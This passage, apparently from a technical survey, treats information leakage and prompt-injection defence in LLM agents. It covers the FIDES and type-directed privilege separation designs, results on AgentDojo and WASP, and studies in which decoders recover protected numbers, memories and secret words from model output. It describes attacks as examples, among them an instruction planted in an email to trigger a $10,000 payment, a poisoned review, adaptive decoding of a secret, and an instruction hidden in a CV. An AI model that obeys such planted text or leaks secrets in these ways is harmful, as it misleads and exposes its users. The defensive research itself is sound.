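after the answer:    "yes", so name     0.01·1 = 0.01
                     "no", so silent    0.99·0 = 0
                     total              0.01
```

The gain rises from 0 to 0.01. No multiple of 0 equals 0.01, so no bound on the ratio can cover this attacker. Measuring each output separately doesn't avoid the problem, because pointwise maximal leakage also assumes non-negative gains. *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025) states this assumption in its definition.

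The bound can also fail when the starting gain is positive. If 51% of people had the illness, naming everyone would give an average gain of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 per person, and the truthful yes/no signal would raise this to 0.51. The gain grows by a factor of about 25, although the capacity theorem allows a factor of at most 2 when gains can't be negative.

Penalties for wrong guesses can reverse the ranking of two leaks. Of the two programs compared earlier, one hides only the last three bits of the secret, and the other prints the secret when it is a multiple of 8. An attacker with eight tries does better with the first. An attacker who is penalized for a wrong guess gets nothing from the first, because any guess among the eight remaining values is wrong seven times in eight, so it is better not to guess. The second program gives the same attacker a certain win in one run out of eight.

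Alvim and colleagues handle penalties with additive leakage, the difference V_g(X|Y) − V_g(X), instead of the ratio. For the publisher, this difference is 0.01. Adding the same amount to every gain leaves the difference unchanged but can greatly alter the ratio. If the publisher received an extra 1 whatever happened, the expected gain would rise from 1 to 1.01, and the ratio of 1.01 would make the leakage look negligible.

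If a true story earns $10,000 and a false one costs $10,000, the signal is worth $100 per person on average, so an attacker who can plant the necessary email for less will make a profit.

Counting outputs does limit the difference, even with penalties. Let R be the largest gap between the best and worst results of any one guess. Alvim and colleagues show that additive leakage is at most R times the average distance between the observer's probabilities before and after the output. The distance d(y) is half the sum of the changes in probability, ignoring their signs. Since no probability can grow by a factor of more than 1/p(y), d(y) is at most 1 − p(y), and so

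```
V_g(X|Y) − V_g(X) ≤ R · Σ_y p(y)·d(y)
                  ≤ R · Σ_y p(y)·(1 − p(y))
                  ≤ R · (1 − 1/|Y|)
```

For a yes/no answer, the last line gives a limit of R/2. The publisher's best and worst results are $20,000 apart, so R is $20,000 and the limit is $10,000 per person. The middle line uses the actual probabilities of "yes" and "no" and gives $396, much closer to the true $100. But all of these limits grow in proportion to R, which doesn't depend on the number of outputs, so even a yes/no answer could end someone's career.

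The difference between an observer's chance of success before and after seeing the output can also be misleading. Alvim and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 matters far more than one from 0.4 to 0.7, although both are increases of 0.3. A designer therefore needs to know both chances.

### What to state besides a number of bits

A clinic might use a model to read patients' files and send a booking program a yes or no on whether each patient needs an appointment this week. Each answer leaks at most one bit. That bound is enough to judge the risk to a random password stored in a patient's file, but it is almost no help in judging the risk to the diagnosis in the same file, because one bit can reveal that the patient is seriously ill.

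The designer should first list the facts that would do harm on their own if revealed, such as a diagnosis, a pregnancy or a report of abuse. No list will be complete. The capacity theorem also applies to the facts missing from the list, but it only limits the factor by which the output can raise an observer's chance of guessing them correctly.

Each fact then needs a prior probability that reflects what the observers who matter already know. An illness may affect 1% of the population but half the patients of a specialist clinic. An employer who has noticed an employee's weekly hospital visits might already put the chance at 30%. The designer can also give the most revealing answer and how often it occurs. For a patient drawn from the general population, that answer would be a "yes", which would occur about once in 100 answers and could raise the probability of the illness from 1% to 100%.

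The observer's potential gain or loss helps predict whether an attack is worthwhile, but the patient may have far more to lose. Someone can lose a job because of a leak that earned the attacker nothing. A designer can calculate additive leakage for both, replacing the observer's gain with the patient's loss in the second calculation.

If the result is unacceptable, a smaller schema won't help the clinic, because a useful answer needs at least two values. The designer could keep the diagnosis out of the files that the model reads, though other entries may still hint at it. Another option is to leave the model no choice of output. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a small set of possible outputs does not by itself protect a chosen fact, but an output fully determined by the task does. If the clinic's rule is that patients need an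 appointment six months after their last one, ordinary code can work out the answer from the date, and a planted instruction can't change it.

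## Agent designs that restrict output types, and how they did in tests

In April 2023 Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed that an assistant should use two models, so that the model that chooses actions never reads text an attacker could have written, such as an instruction hidden in an email. A privileged model takes the user's request and calls the tools. A quarantined model reads the emails and web pages but has no tools. When the quarantined model writes a summary, for example, ordinary code stores it in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can then have the code show the user the summary without reading it.

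Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, describe the pattern as passing back only sealed variables. But according to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Willison also allowed the privileged model to see restricted answers, such as which of several fixed classes a text belongs to. Without an exception like this, the design can't handle a request like "if anyone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar", because the privileged model has to learn whether anyone asked.

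### Labels and hidden variables in FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, an agent design based on Willison's pattern. Each label marks data as trusted or untrusted and gives its secrecy, which can be a list of the people allowed to read it. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people allowed to read every source may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one email, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

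It is difficult to tell which parts of a language model's input influenced its answer, so FIDES gives each answer the combined label of everything the model has read. A single email from a stranger therefore makes every later action in the conversation untrusted.

Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for the policy that checks these labels before a tool runs. A consequential action, such as a payment, must have a trusted label. A tool that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. The second rule would stop a hijacked agent from sending data to people who may not read it, though it would not stop a prompt injection by itself. A designer can waive this rule when the action is trusted, on the assumption that the user meant to share the data. Security researchers call this robust declassification.

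FIDES checks each field that a tool returns so that one email doesn't taint the whole conversation. If a field has a more restrictive label than the conversation, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows only the variable's name to the planner, the part of the agent that decides each next step. The planner might see when an email arrived but not its subject or body.

The planner can then pass the variable to a tool or query the quarantined model about it. It can also inspect the variable, which adds the contents and their label to the conversation.

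### The type order, and one task through it

The quarantined model's answers are untrusted too, because it has read the emails. Inspecting even a "yes" would therefore block a later payment. Costa and colleagues avoid this by adding the answer's type to its label, with types ordered by how much information they can carry:

```
Boolean ⊑ enumeration ⊑ string

label = ( (trust, secrecy), type )
```

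The planner supplies the output schema and constrained decoding enforces it, so the program can rely on the output's type without trusting the model that wrote the answer. A policy can then let an untrusted Boolean influence a consequential action while refusing an untrusted string. Allowing the Boolean is a form of endorsement when the concern is trust, and a form of declassification when the concern is secrecy. In both cases, the designer decides in advance that a small enough answer is acceptable.

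Suppose the user asks the agent to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can do this in five steps:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and the program stores the untrusted emails in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting, and demands a Boolean.
3. The planner inspects the answer, so the conversation now contains one untrusted Boolean.
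4. If the answer is true, the planner asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants, which go into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without inspecting it.

A policy that ignored types would block the last step because the conversation contains untrusted content. Costa and colleagues argue for a looser policy, since a Boolean alone is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. The quarantined model could also pick from an enumeration of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email.

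Trusted data must carry the lowest type in the order, whatever its form, though Costa and colleagues do not spell this out. The user's request, for example, is text. If the program labelled it as a string, combining it with an untrusted Boolean would produce the label "untrusted string", and the policy would refuse the action after all.

### What one bit of influence can decide

Costa and colleagues write that a Boolean limits the influence of untrusted information to 1 bit. That is correct for the answer the planner inspects, but the meeting task also sends untrusted details to the calendar. The email's writer has one bit of influence over whether the agent creates an event, and can also choose the date, time and guests. A stricter policy could require trusted details, but then the agent couldn't complete the task, because the details exist only in the email.

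One bit can be enough for an attacker even when the user has fixed the payee and the amount. Suppose the user says, "Pay my builder $10,000 if his email shows that the work passed inspection," and the quarantined model returns only yes or no. The builder can write an instruction to answer yes into his email, or lie about the inspection, and the agent will pay him.

Costa and colleagues publish an example run with the same structure. A user wanted a room at a Paris hotel if its rating was higher than 4. The planner inspected one Boolean, found it was true, and booked four nights. Anyone who can post a review could try to make that Boolean true.

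The restriction still prevents the builder from redirecting the money to another account, raising the amount or making the agent forward the user's mail, because neither a yes nor a no can lead to those actions. The type therefore limits how many actions an attacker can choose between, and a designer can check whether each one would be tolerable. Creating an unwanted calendar event probably is, but paying $10,000 for unfinished work may not be.

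Many payments need more than a Boolean. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of information flow in agents, discusses a banking agent that reads an account number and an amount from an untrusted file and passes them to a payment tool. A rule that accepts only small sets of answers would reject both values, even though the agent needs them to make the payment. If the user has a list of saved payees, the quarantined model could choose a payee from that list. An attacker could then trigger a payment to the wrong saved payee, but not to an account outside the list.

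### Why the type doesn't count repeated answers

A planner that inspects many Booleans receives many bits, but the label doesn't change. FIDES combines labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔, and joining a type with itself gives the same type:

```
Boolean ⊔ Boolean = Boolean
```

After 20 inspected Booleans, the label is still "untrusted Boolean", although 20 answers are enough to reveal a whole login code. The label stays the same because such labels form a lattice, in which joining any element with itself changes nothing. A type order can limit the size of each answer, but limiting the total requires a separate counter, such as the leakage budgets described earlier.

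The risk depends on which questions the planner generates. An attacker who writes an email doesn't write these questions, and the meeting task doesn't require any that extract an account number one bit at a time. But if the user asks the agent to handle every message in the inbox, the planner may generate one or more questions about each email, and an attacker who sends ten emails can then influence ten decisions.

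### What explicit secrecy covers

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. An agent has this property if, when two versions of its stored data differ only in their secret parts, applying the same sequence of steps to both leaves their public parts identical. Such an agent cannot copy a secret, or part of one, into a place that the public can read.

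Explicit secrecy doesn't cover the agent's choice of steps. Suppose an agent reads a confidential test result and fetches a public web page about treatment only if the result is positive. The contents of the request don't depend on the result, so explicit secrecy holds, but whoever runs the website can infer from the request that the test was positive. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can learn something from the sequence of tool calls, and that their model excludes timing and the length of network packets. The proof also treats the language model as deterministic.

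Non-interference, a stronger property, would require public results to be the same whatever the secret, even when the agent chooses its own steps. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive because it would in effect forbid the agent to use any tool that might change public data after using a tool that might have read a secret. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, also enforce only explicit secrecy.

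Restricted answers can partly fill this gap. If the planner learns about a secret only through three inspected Booleans, its choice of tools can reveal at most 3 bits about the secret, because that choice can't carry more information about it than the Booleans do. This requires the program to hide secret data from the planner. In their tests, Costa and colleagues hid data only when it was untrusted, so the planner could read confidential data from trusted sources in full.

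### Types that cannot carry an instruction

Jacob and colleagues approach the problem from the side of prompt injection. Their design, type-directed privilege separation, also has a quarantined and a privileged agent, but lets data pass from one to the other if it has one of four types:

| Type | Why Jacob and colleagues allow it |
|---|---|
| Integer | A number can't express a command |
| Floating-point number | The same reason |
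| Boolean | It is equivalent to choosing 0 or 1 |
| Enumeration | The developer has checked every label in advance |

Even short free text may not pass, because it could contain an instruction. The quarantined agent may return several permitted values in an object or a list. Jacob and colleagues recommend a small maximum length for lists, since an attacker might encode text in a long series of numbers.

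A single integer with no upper limit has the same weakness, because a 40-digit number can encode any sentence of 20 printable characters. For an attack to work, the privileged model would have to decode the number and obey the result. That seems unlikely when it hasn't been instructed to do so, but no proof rules it out. Setting a range for every integer removes the doubt and takes little effort.

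FIDES orders types by capacity, while Jacob and colleagues choose types that can't express instructions, and the two criteria can disagree. A string of at most two printable characters can carry about 13 bits, while an unlimited integer can carry any number. Ranking by capacity would therefore favour the string, but Jacob and colleagues would reject it and allow the integer. Their criterion suits data entering a model, where the danger is that the model follows instructions in what it reads. It doesn't protect secrets, because an integer can hold a login code.

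### Three agents with typed answers

Jacob and colleagues built three agents that need information from untrusted text to decide what to do. They attacked each agent with and without the defence.

The shopping agent searches WebShop, a simulated store, for products that match a user's request. Product reviews are the untrusted text. The quarantined agent turns each review into two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. The attack added a warning to one review, claiming that the product was a banned substance and that the agent must leave the page.

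Using the median adds protection that the types don't provide. One review can carry 6.9 bits in its two scores, but if there are many reviews, a single false one can barely move the median. An attacker who writes more than half of the reviews can set the median to any allowed score.

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined agent reduces the other person's messages to a list of time slots from a fixed set and puts the meeting's description in a sealed variable. In the attack, the other person asked for the user's calendar data, including every event's description.

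The bug-fixing agent repairs software after reading a public bug report. The quarantined agent returns a category for the bug, an estimate of how extensive the repair will be, and a list of places in the code, each given by a file number, line numbers and a role. Another model uses this output to write three repair plans without seeing the report. A quarantined judge, which has seen the report, picks one plan and returns only its number. The attack was an instruction to create an unrelated file.

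| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence did not measurably reduce performance where a few numbers or time slots contain what the agent needs to know, but the bug fixer succeeded about a third less often with it. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the importance of the bug report's wording, which often explains what the program should have done.

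The bug fixer also received far more than the one bit that the builder in the payment example needs to get $10,000. In a project with 4,000 files of 1,000 lines each, naming one place in the code and its role takes about 34 bits, but an attacker who controls all 34 bits can only point the agent at the wrong lines.

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't prevent this kind of misinformation. They also report that finding a suitable set of fields for the bug fixer took considerable testing.

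### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. It contains 97 user tasks and 36 goals for attackers, who hide instructions in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues used an attack in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has.

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. Twenty succeeded against a defence in which the model discards unnecessary tools at the start. Hiding data in variables did not stop every attack by itself, because the planner could still inspect an untrusted variable and then act on it. With policy checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or the basic agent.

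These counts come from a manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues excluded cases such as attempts that the policy blocked, actions that it allowed because they leaked nothing, and attacks that only changed what the agent told the user. One of the attacker's goals was to make the assistant praise a particular destination, which could still mislead a user into booking a trip there.

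The labelling also made a result of zero more likely. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so every attack arrived through data already marked as untrusted. In a real mailbox, someone has to decide which fields to trust without knowing the attacks in advance.

The protection reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. These are the results without attacks for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024:

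| Environment | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average | 84% | 44% | 61% |

FIDES completed 16 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic agent did under the same policies, and 23 points fewer than the agent with no protection. With GPT-4o, its lead over the basic agent was 8 points. It did worse than the basic agent in the travel environment, where policies allow many tools to run in an untrusted conversation, so hiding data brings little benefit and makes the task harder for the model.

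None of these figures tests the type order. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they evaluated because they found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. Their classification of the tasks suggests it might have mattered in banking and Slack, where about 43% of tasks require the planner to learn something from the data before choosing its next step, compared with 5% of the office tasks. But some of those banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and a Boolean could not convey those instructions.

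### Asking the user instead

PRUDENTIA, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, asks the user when a policy would block an action. The planner knows the labels and policies, and must justify its plan before it inspects a variable. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data before reading it. For example, if an email lists ten tasks and the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again. An agent that read the email without endorsement would need ten separate approvals.

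User endorsement doesn't limit how much information gets through. It makes the whole email trusted, so an instruction that the user overlooks becomes as trusted as the ten jobs. A type rule limits capacity, but it accepts a Boolean without anyone considering what the Boolean will be used to decide. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking, and they leave the design of safer prompts to future work. They decided against a similar option for releasing secrets because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

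They judged each agent by how many tasks it completed and how often it needed a person. With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, the averages over five runs were:

| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed without any approval | Approvals in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels and policies | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
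| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA's advantage over FIDES depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and needed about three times as many approvals. It also cost about twice as much to run, at 4 to 6 cents per task. Kolluri and colleagues observe that reasoning models handle hidden variables and label rules better.

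Kolluri and colleagues report that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo. They present this as a consequence of the design, not a measurement, and they assume that the person reviewing a harmful action would always stop it. They counted approvals in runs without attacks, assuming that the person approves every request.

The PRUDENTIA evaluation used WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, to measure attacks in simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. Attackers hide instructions in posts or issue reports, and an attack counts as successful if it diverts the agent from the user's task, even if the attacker's goal is not achieved. Across four models, attacks succeeded against the basic agent in 15% to 29% of the GitLab tests and 36% to 61% of the Reddit tests. None succeeded against PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model.

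In WASP, the user asks the agent to comment on a post or upvote one. The agent can do either without learning anything from what other people wrote, so PRUDENTIA could leave all the untrusted text hidden. The result supports keeping untrusted text away from the planner, but it doesn't show how safe typed answers are.

### Attacks completed and bits leaked

All of these tests count completed tasks and successful attacks, not how much an observer could learn. The calendar agent shows that these can differ greatly. Jacob and colleagues put a marker word in every event's description and counted an attack as successful if the agent sent an email containing the word. The defended agent never sent such an email.

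But the agent has to propose meeting times, and each proposal reveals an hour when the user is free. The simulated calendars have 63 one-hour slots a week, so the pattern of free and busy hours could contain up to 63 bits. Someone who keeps rejecting proposals can learn more of that pattern with each email, without any prompt injection, and the test would still record no leak. The test would also miss a leak if an undefended agent described a private appointment in its own words and left out the marker.

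An experiment could measure this leak by changing only the secret, running the agent many times with each version of it, and checking how well an observer could use the emails, tool calls and response times to tell the versions apart. Neither AgentDojo nor WASP does this, and their success rates cannot be converted into bits.

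## Laboratory measurements of what model output gives away

Some laboratory studies from 2026 vary only the secret and test how well an observer can read it from the output. The researchers have no channel table from which to calculate the leak, so they estimate it by acting as the observer. They put secrets they chose into the model's input, collect the outputs, and usually train a second model, called a decoder, to predict the secret from the output. Then they score the decoder's predictions on outputs from new runs.

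### What a decoder's score can prove

No decoder can guess better than the best possible observer, and the best possible observer cannot beat the counting bound. On average, then,

```
decoder's accuracy  ≤  V(X|Y)  ≤  |Y| · V(X)
```

A decoder therefore gives a lower estimate of the leak, and a count of outputs gives an upper one. If a decoder names a random two-digit number correctly 30% of the time, compared with 1% for blind guessing, the min-entropy leakage is at least log2 30, or 4.9 bits. A decoder that does no better than blind guessing is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, because the output may contain a pattern the decoder failed to learn.

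Even a perfect decoder can score far below the counting bound, because it measures only what the model gave away in the experiment.

Most decoders give a probability for every possible secret, and these probabilities also provide a lower estimate of mutual information. If q(x|y) is the probability that the decoder assigned to the true secret, then

```
I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) − average of log2( 1 / q(x|y) )
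```

The average on the right is the cross-entropy, the decoder's remaining uncertainty about the secret. It is never smaller than the true remaining uncertainty, because no decoder can achieve a lower cross-entropy than one that uses the exact probabilities.

Both estimates need enough test runs to average out luck. Researchers who try many decoders and report the best score on the same test runs tend to overstate the leak. One check is to shuffle the secrets among the outputs and train the decoder again. Shuffling breaks the link between secrets and outputs, so the decoder's score should drop to chance.

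### Eight models with a number to protect

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number and ordered them never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then sent 18 harmless requests, such as listing 20 random numbers, inventing a basketball score sheet or writing a recipe. For each number length, they drew 1,000 secret numbers, collected ten responses to every request for each secret, and held back a tenth of the secrets for testing.

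The decoders, most of them small language models, received only the text. Access to token scores might raise the estimates, since in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests it greatly reduced the number of queries attackers needed.

A random two-digit number has 6.64 bits of entropy. The table shows how much uncertainty remained for seven of the models, in the best case over all requests and decoders:

| Model | Uncertainty left | Leak of at least |
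|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 bits | 6.10 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.06 bits | 4.58 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.94 bits | 3.70 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.09 bits | 3.55 bits |
| Grok 4 | 5.21 bits | 1.43 bits |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.52 bits | 0.12 bits |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.62 bits | 0.02 bits |

The eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also leaked strongly.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus, the best decoders identified every test number correctly, which corresponds to a min-entropy leakage of the full 6.64 bits. The figures in the table are lower because they are based on cross-entropy, which also depends on how much probability the decoder assigns to the right digit. A decoder can rank the right digit first every time and still give it a probability of only 50%, which counts as one bit of remaining uncertainty per digit.

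The two-digit test was easier than it sounds because all 63 different values among the test secrets had also occurred in training. The decoder only had to recognise how the model behaves with a number it had already studied. A real attacker could prepare in the same way, since there are only 100 two-digit numbers. In a separate test on ten values held out of training, decoders got 70% of the digits right for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% for Opus, though these figures are not strictly comparable with the main results.

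A decoder can't rely on having seen longer numbers in training. Only five of the 98 different four-digit test values had occurred there, and none of the eight-digit ones had. The decoders still named the whole four-digit number 82% of the time for Opus and 44% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Blind guessing succeeds once in 10,000 tries, so these rates correspond to min-entropy leakages of about 13.0 and 12.1 bits, out of a possible 13.3.

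The Opus result came from an adaptive attack. Once the decoder had guessed the first digit, the attacker asked for random numbers beginning with that digit, then repeated the process for each remaining position. Without adaptation, the decoders recovered 44% of the Opus numbers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, adaptation reduced recovery from 44% to 23%.

For eight-digit numbers, the best decoder got 41% of the digits right for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% by chance. The leak was concentrated in the leading digits, and the first digit could be recovered every time.

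GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast resisted decoding best. Fairoze and colleagues write that decoders did no better than chance on either model for numbers of four or more digits. But they also report that decoders found the first digit of an eight-digit number more than 30% of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, so the claim seems too strong for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Training a decoder for short numbers is cheap. The full set of queries for two digits cost about $7 on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $523 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The adaptive four-digit attack on Opus cost about $5,000. An attacker pays once to query the public model with invented secrets, and can then use the decoder against anyone whose assistant runs on the same model.

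Requests for lists of random numbers leaked the most, while open-ended writing revealed nothing measurable about a two-digit secret. Ordinary text can still carry a smaller secret. In another test, the researchers used 178 requests from real users and a one-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder that compared the meaning and wording of Opus's replies still identified the secret digit 61% of the time.

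### How avoiding a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues think the models leak the protected value by avoiding it. For example, a model that must protect 47 tends to leave it out when asked for random numbers, and an observer who collects enough of those numbers can see the gap.

This explanation does not fully account for a decoder that is always right. Suppose a model picks uniformly from all two-digit numbers except 47 and writes ten lists of 25. About eight other values will also be missing from the 250 numbers by chance, so an observer who guesses among the missing values will be right about one time in eight. A decoder that is always right must therefore be using other information as well. One likely source is that models are poor at choosing at random. If a model usually includes certain numbers in its lists, it is easy to notice when one of them is missing.

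Leaving out one value is also not enough to explain the eight-digit result, because an observer can't tell from a few hundred numbers which of 100 million values a model is avoiding. The first digit was still recoverable, so the protected number must have changed the model's choice of leading digits as well.

Two experiments support the link between protecting a number and leaking it. In the first, the researchers placed several other numbers of the same length beside the secret. From the models that leaked, decoders could recover the protected number but never the others. In the second, the researchers varied the wording of the instruction, and insisting more strongly on secrecy made the number easier to recover from some models. For Opus, decoders got 64% of the digits right under a long, formal confidentiality policy and 5% under a one-line request to keep the number private. GPT-5.4 showed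 the same pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under all five wordings.

The comparison between models is weaker evidence. Across the eight models, those that avoided the number more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But the correlation comes mostly from the difference between models that leak and models that don't. Opus avoided the number slightly less than GPT-5.4 and leaked more.

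### Personal facts, and a number under attack

The same method can test for facts about a person. Fairoze and colleagues gave Opus random selections from 15 stored memories about one invented user and asked it to write everyday texts, such as an email explaining a change in productivity at work. A decoder then predicted whether a particular memory had been in the input. It detected 64% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent.

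If a memory is equally likely to be present or absent, these rates raise the observer's chance of being right from 50% to 66%. The min-entropy leakage is 0.40 bit, and the mutual information is 0.07 bit. The leak is far smaller than for the numbers, but it includes memories that the text never mentions. In one email, the decoder detected that the input included a note about two books on adoption, although the email didn't discuss them.

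Fairoze and colleagues compared the decoder with a language model that looked for memories stated in the text, which is how many privacy tests detect leaks. The language model found 8% of the memories that were present and falsely flagged 2.4% of those that were not. At the same false-alarm rate, the decoder found 14%. An automatic check based only on meaning can therefore pass a text that still leaks information, though this experiment covers one profile and one model.

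Besides the harmless requests, in which nobody was steering the model, Fairoze and colleagues tested a personal assistant under prompt injection, with a US Social Security number among its files. Their decoder recovered all nine digits, about 30 bits, in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model disclosed the number when asked for it directly. During the attack, however, Opus wrote the number in plain text in 69 of the 70 trials, so anyone who could read all of its output could have recovered it more often than the decoder did.

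### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether models leak the meaning of a secret word in their writing. They gave each of seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and had it write a story of about 450 words. None of the stories contained the secret word.

A second model, with no special training, acted as the observer in two tests. In one, it read a story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word. In the other, it read two stories written with different secrets and had to say which belonged to a given word, so guessing blindly would succeed half the time. In these results, each model read its own stories:

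| Model | Chose the right story | Named the exact word, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 1 |

For Llama 4, the rise from 50% to 79.3% is a min-entropy leakage of 0.67 bit, out of the one bit needed to tell two words apart.

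A score well below 50% is also a leak, because an observer who knows about it can reverse every answer. The effect was strongest when the researchers told the models to avoid all themes and images related to the word. One model with the secret "patience" wrote about a man who smashed a plate and drove off at high speed. Under this instruction, GPT-5.4 chose the right story only 8.8% of the time, so reversing its answers would be right 91% of the time. But the stronger instruction made the exact word much harder to name. Across all seven models, correct guesses fell from 45 to 2 out of 210.

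The estimate of leakage depended on which model read the stories. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 87% of the time, while DeepSeek matched the same stories 78% of the time. Opus's result is a lower bound on the information the stories contained, so DeepSeek's score was an underestimate.

Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) showed no detectable leak, but with the 70-billion-parameter model, readers chose the right story 84% of the time. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the figure was 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83–84% at 12 billion and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep track of their instructions better and write more varied text, so the secret can influence more choices. The three Llama models came from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

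Leakage also depended on the form of the text. Only Llama 4 clearly leaked in five-paragraph essays, and no model leaked measurably in jokes of about a dozen words. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words and the same library joke for the other four. With no secret, it always told the library joke.

A trained decoder might extract information from the short jokes, which Holtzman and West conclude leak nothing. The untrained reader had no way to know this pattern, but if Opus kept to it, an observer who had learned it could tell from the atoms joke that Opus held a secret. An observer who already knew that there was a secret could use the library joke to narrow the 15 words to four.

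### An upper estimate from the model's derivatives

In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) propose a different upper estimate, Geometric Information Flow, based on how the model responds to small changes in its input.

A language model converts each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method measures how much the next output token would reveal about a little random noise if that noise were added to the embeddings of one part of the input, such as a sentence from an email. If the noise barely changes the probabilities of the next token, little information flows from that sentence to the output.

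Calculating this exactly would take far too long, so Štorek and colleagues treat the model as if it responded to the noise in a straight line. Let J be the table of derivatives of the model's final internal state with respect to the embedding (the Jacobian), W the matrix that turns this state into token scores, and p the probabilities of the next token. Then

```
F   = diag(p) − p·pᵀ
M   = Jᵀ·Wᵀ·F·W·J
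GIF = ½ · log det( I + τ·M ) = ½ · Σ_i log( 1 + τ·λ_i )
```

F describes how strongly the probabilities respond to a change in the scores, and M describes how strongly they respond to a change in the embedding. Each λ_i is the sensitivity in one direction, and τ is the variance of the noise. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

Štorek and colleagues prove a local guarantee. They assume that close to the actual input, the error of the straight-line approximation grows no faster than the square of the change in the input. Under that assumption, the mutual information between the noise and the next token is at most GIF plus an error term that shrinks faster than τ as the noise approaches zero. A computer has checked the proof, but the proof doesn't give the size of the error term for any particular amount of noise.

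Real secrets differ by more than small amounts of noise. Suppose a model reads a login code beginning with 1 and is almost certain to output that digit. A slight change to the embedding of the 1 leaves the model almost as certain, so GIF can be close to zero. But replacing the 1 with a 7 would change the output completely, and an observer who sees the output learns the digit, which is 3.3 bits of information. The theorem still holds, because it concerns only tiny changes around one input, but GIF can't serve as an upper limit on what an observer learns about the code.

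Štorek and colleagues give an example in which a job applicant hides an instruction in his CV and an agent recommends hiring him. GIF assigns 82 bits of flow to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's instructions and 16 to the remaining text. These are bits of information about artificial noise, so they should be read as a way to compare parts of the input.

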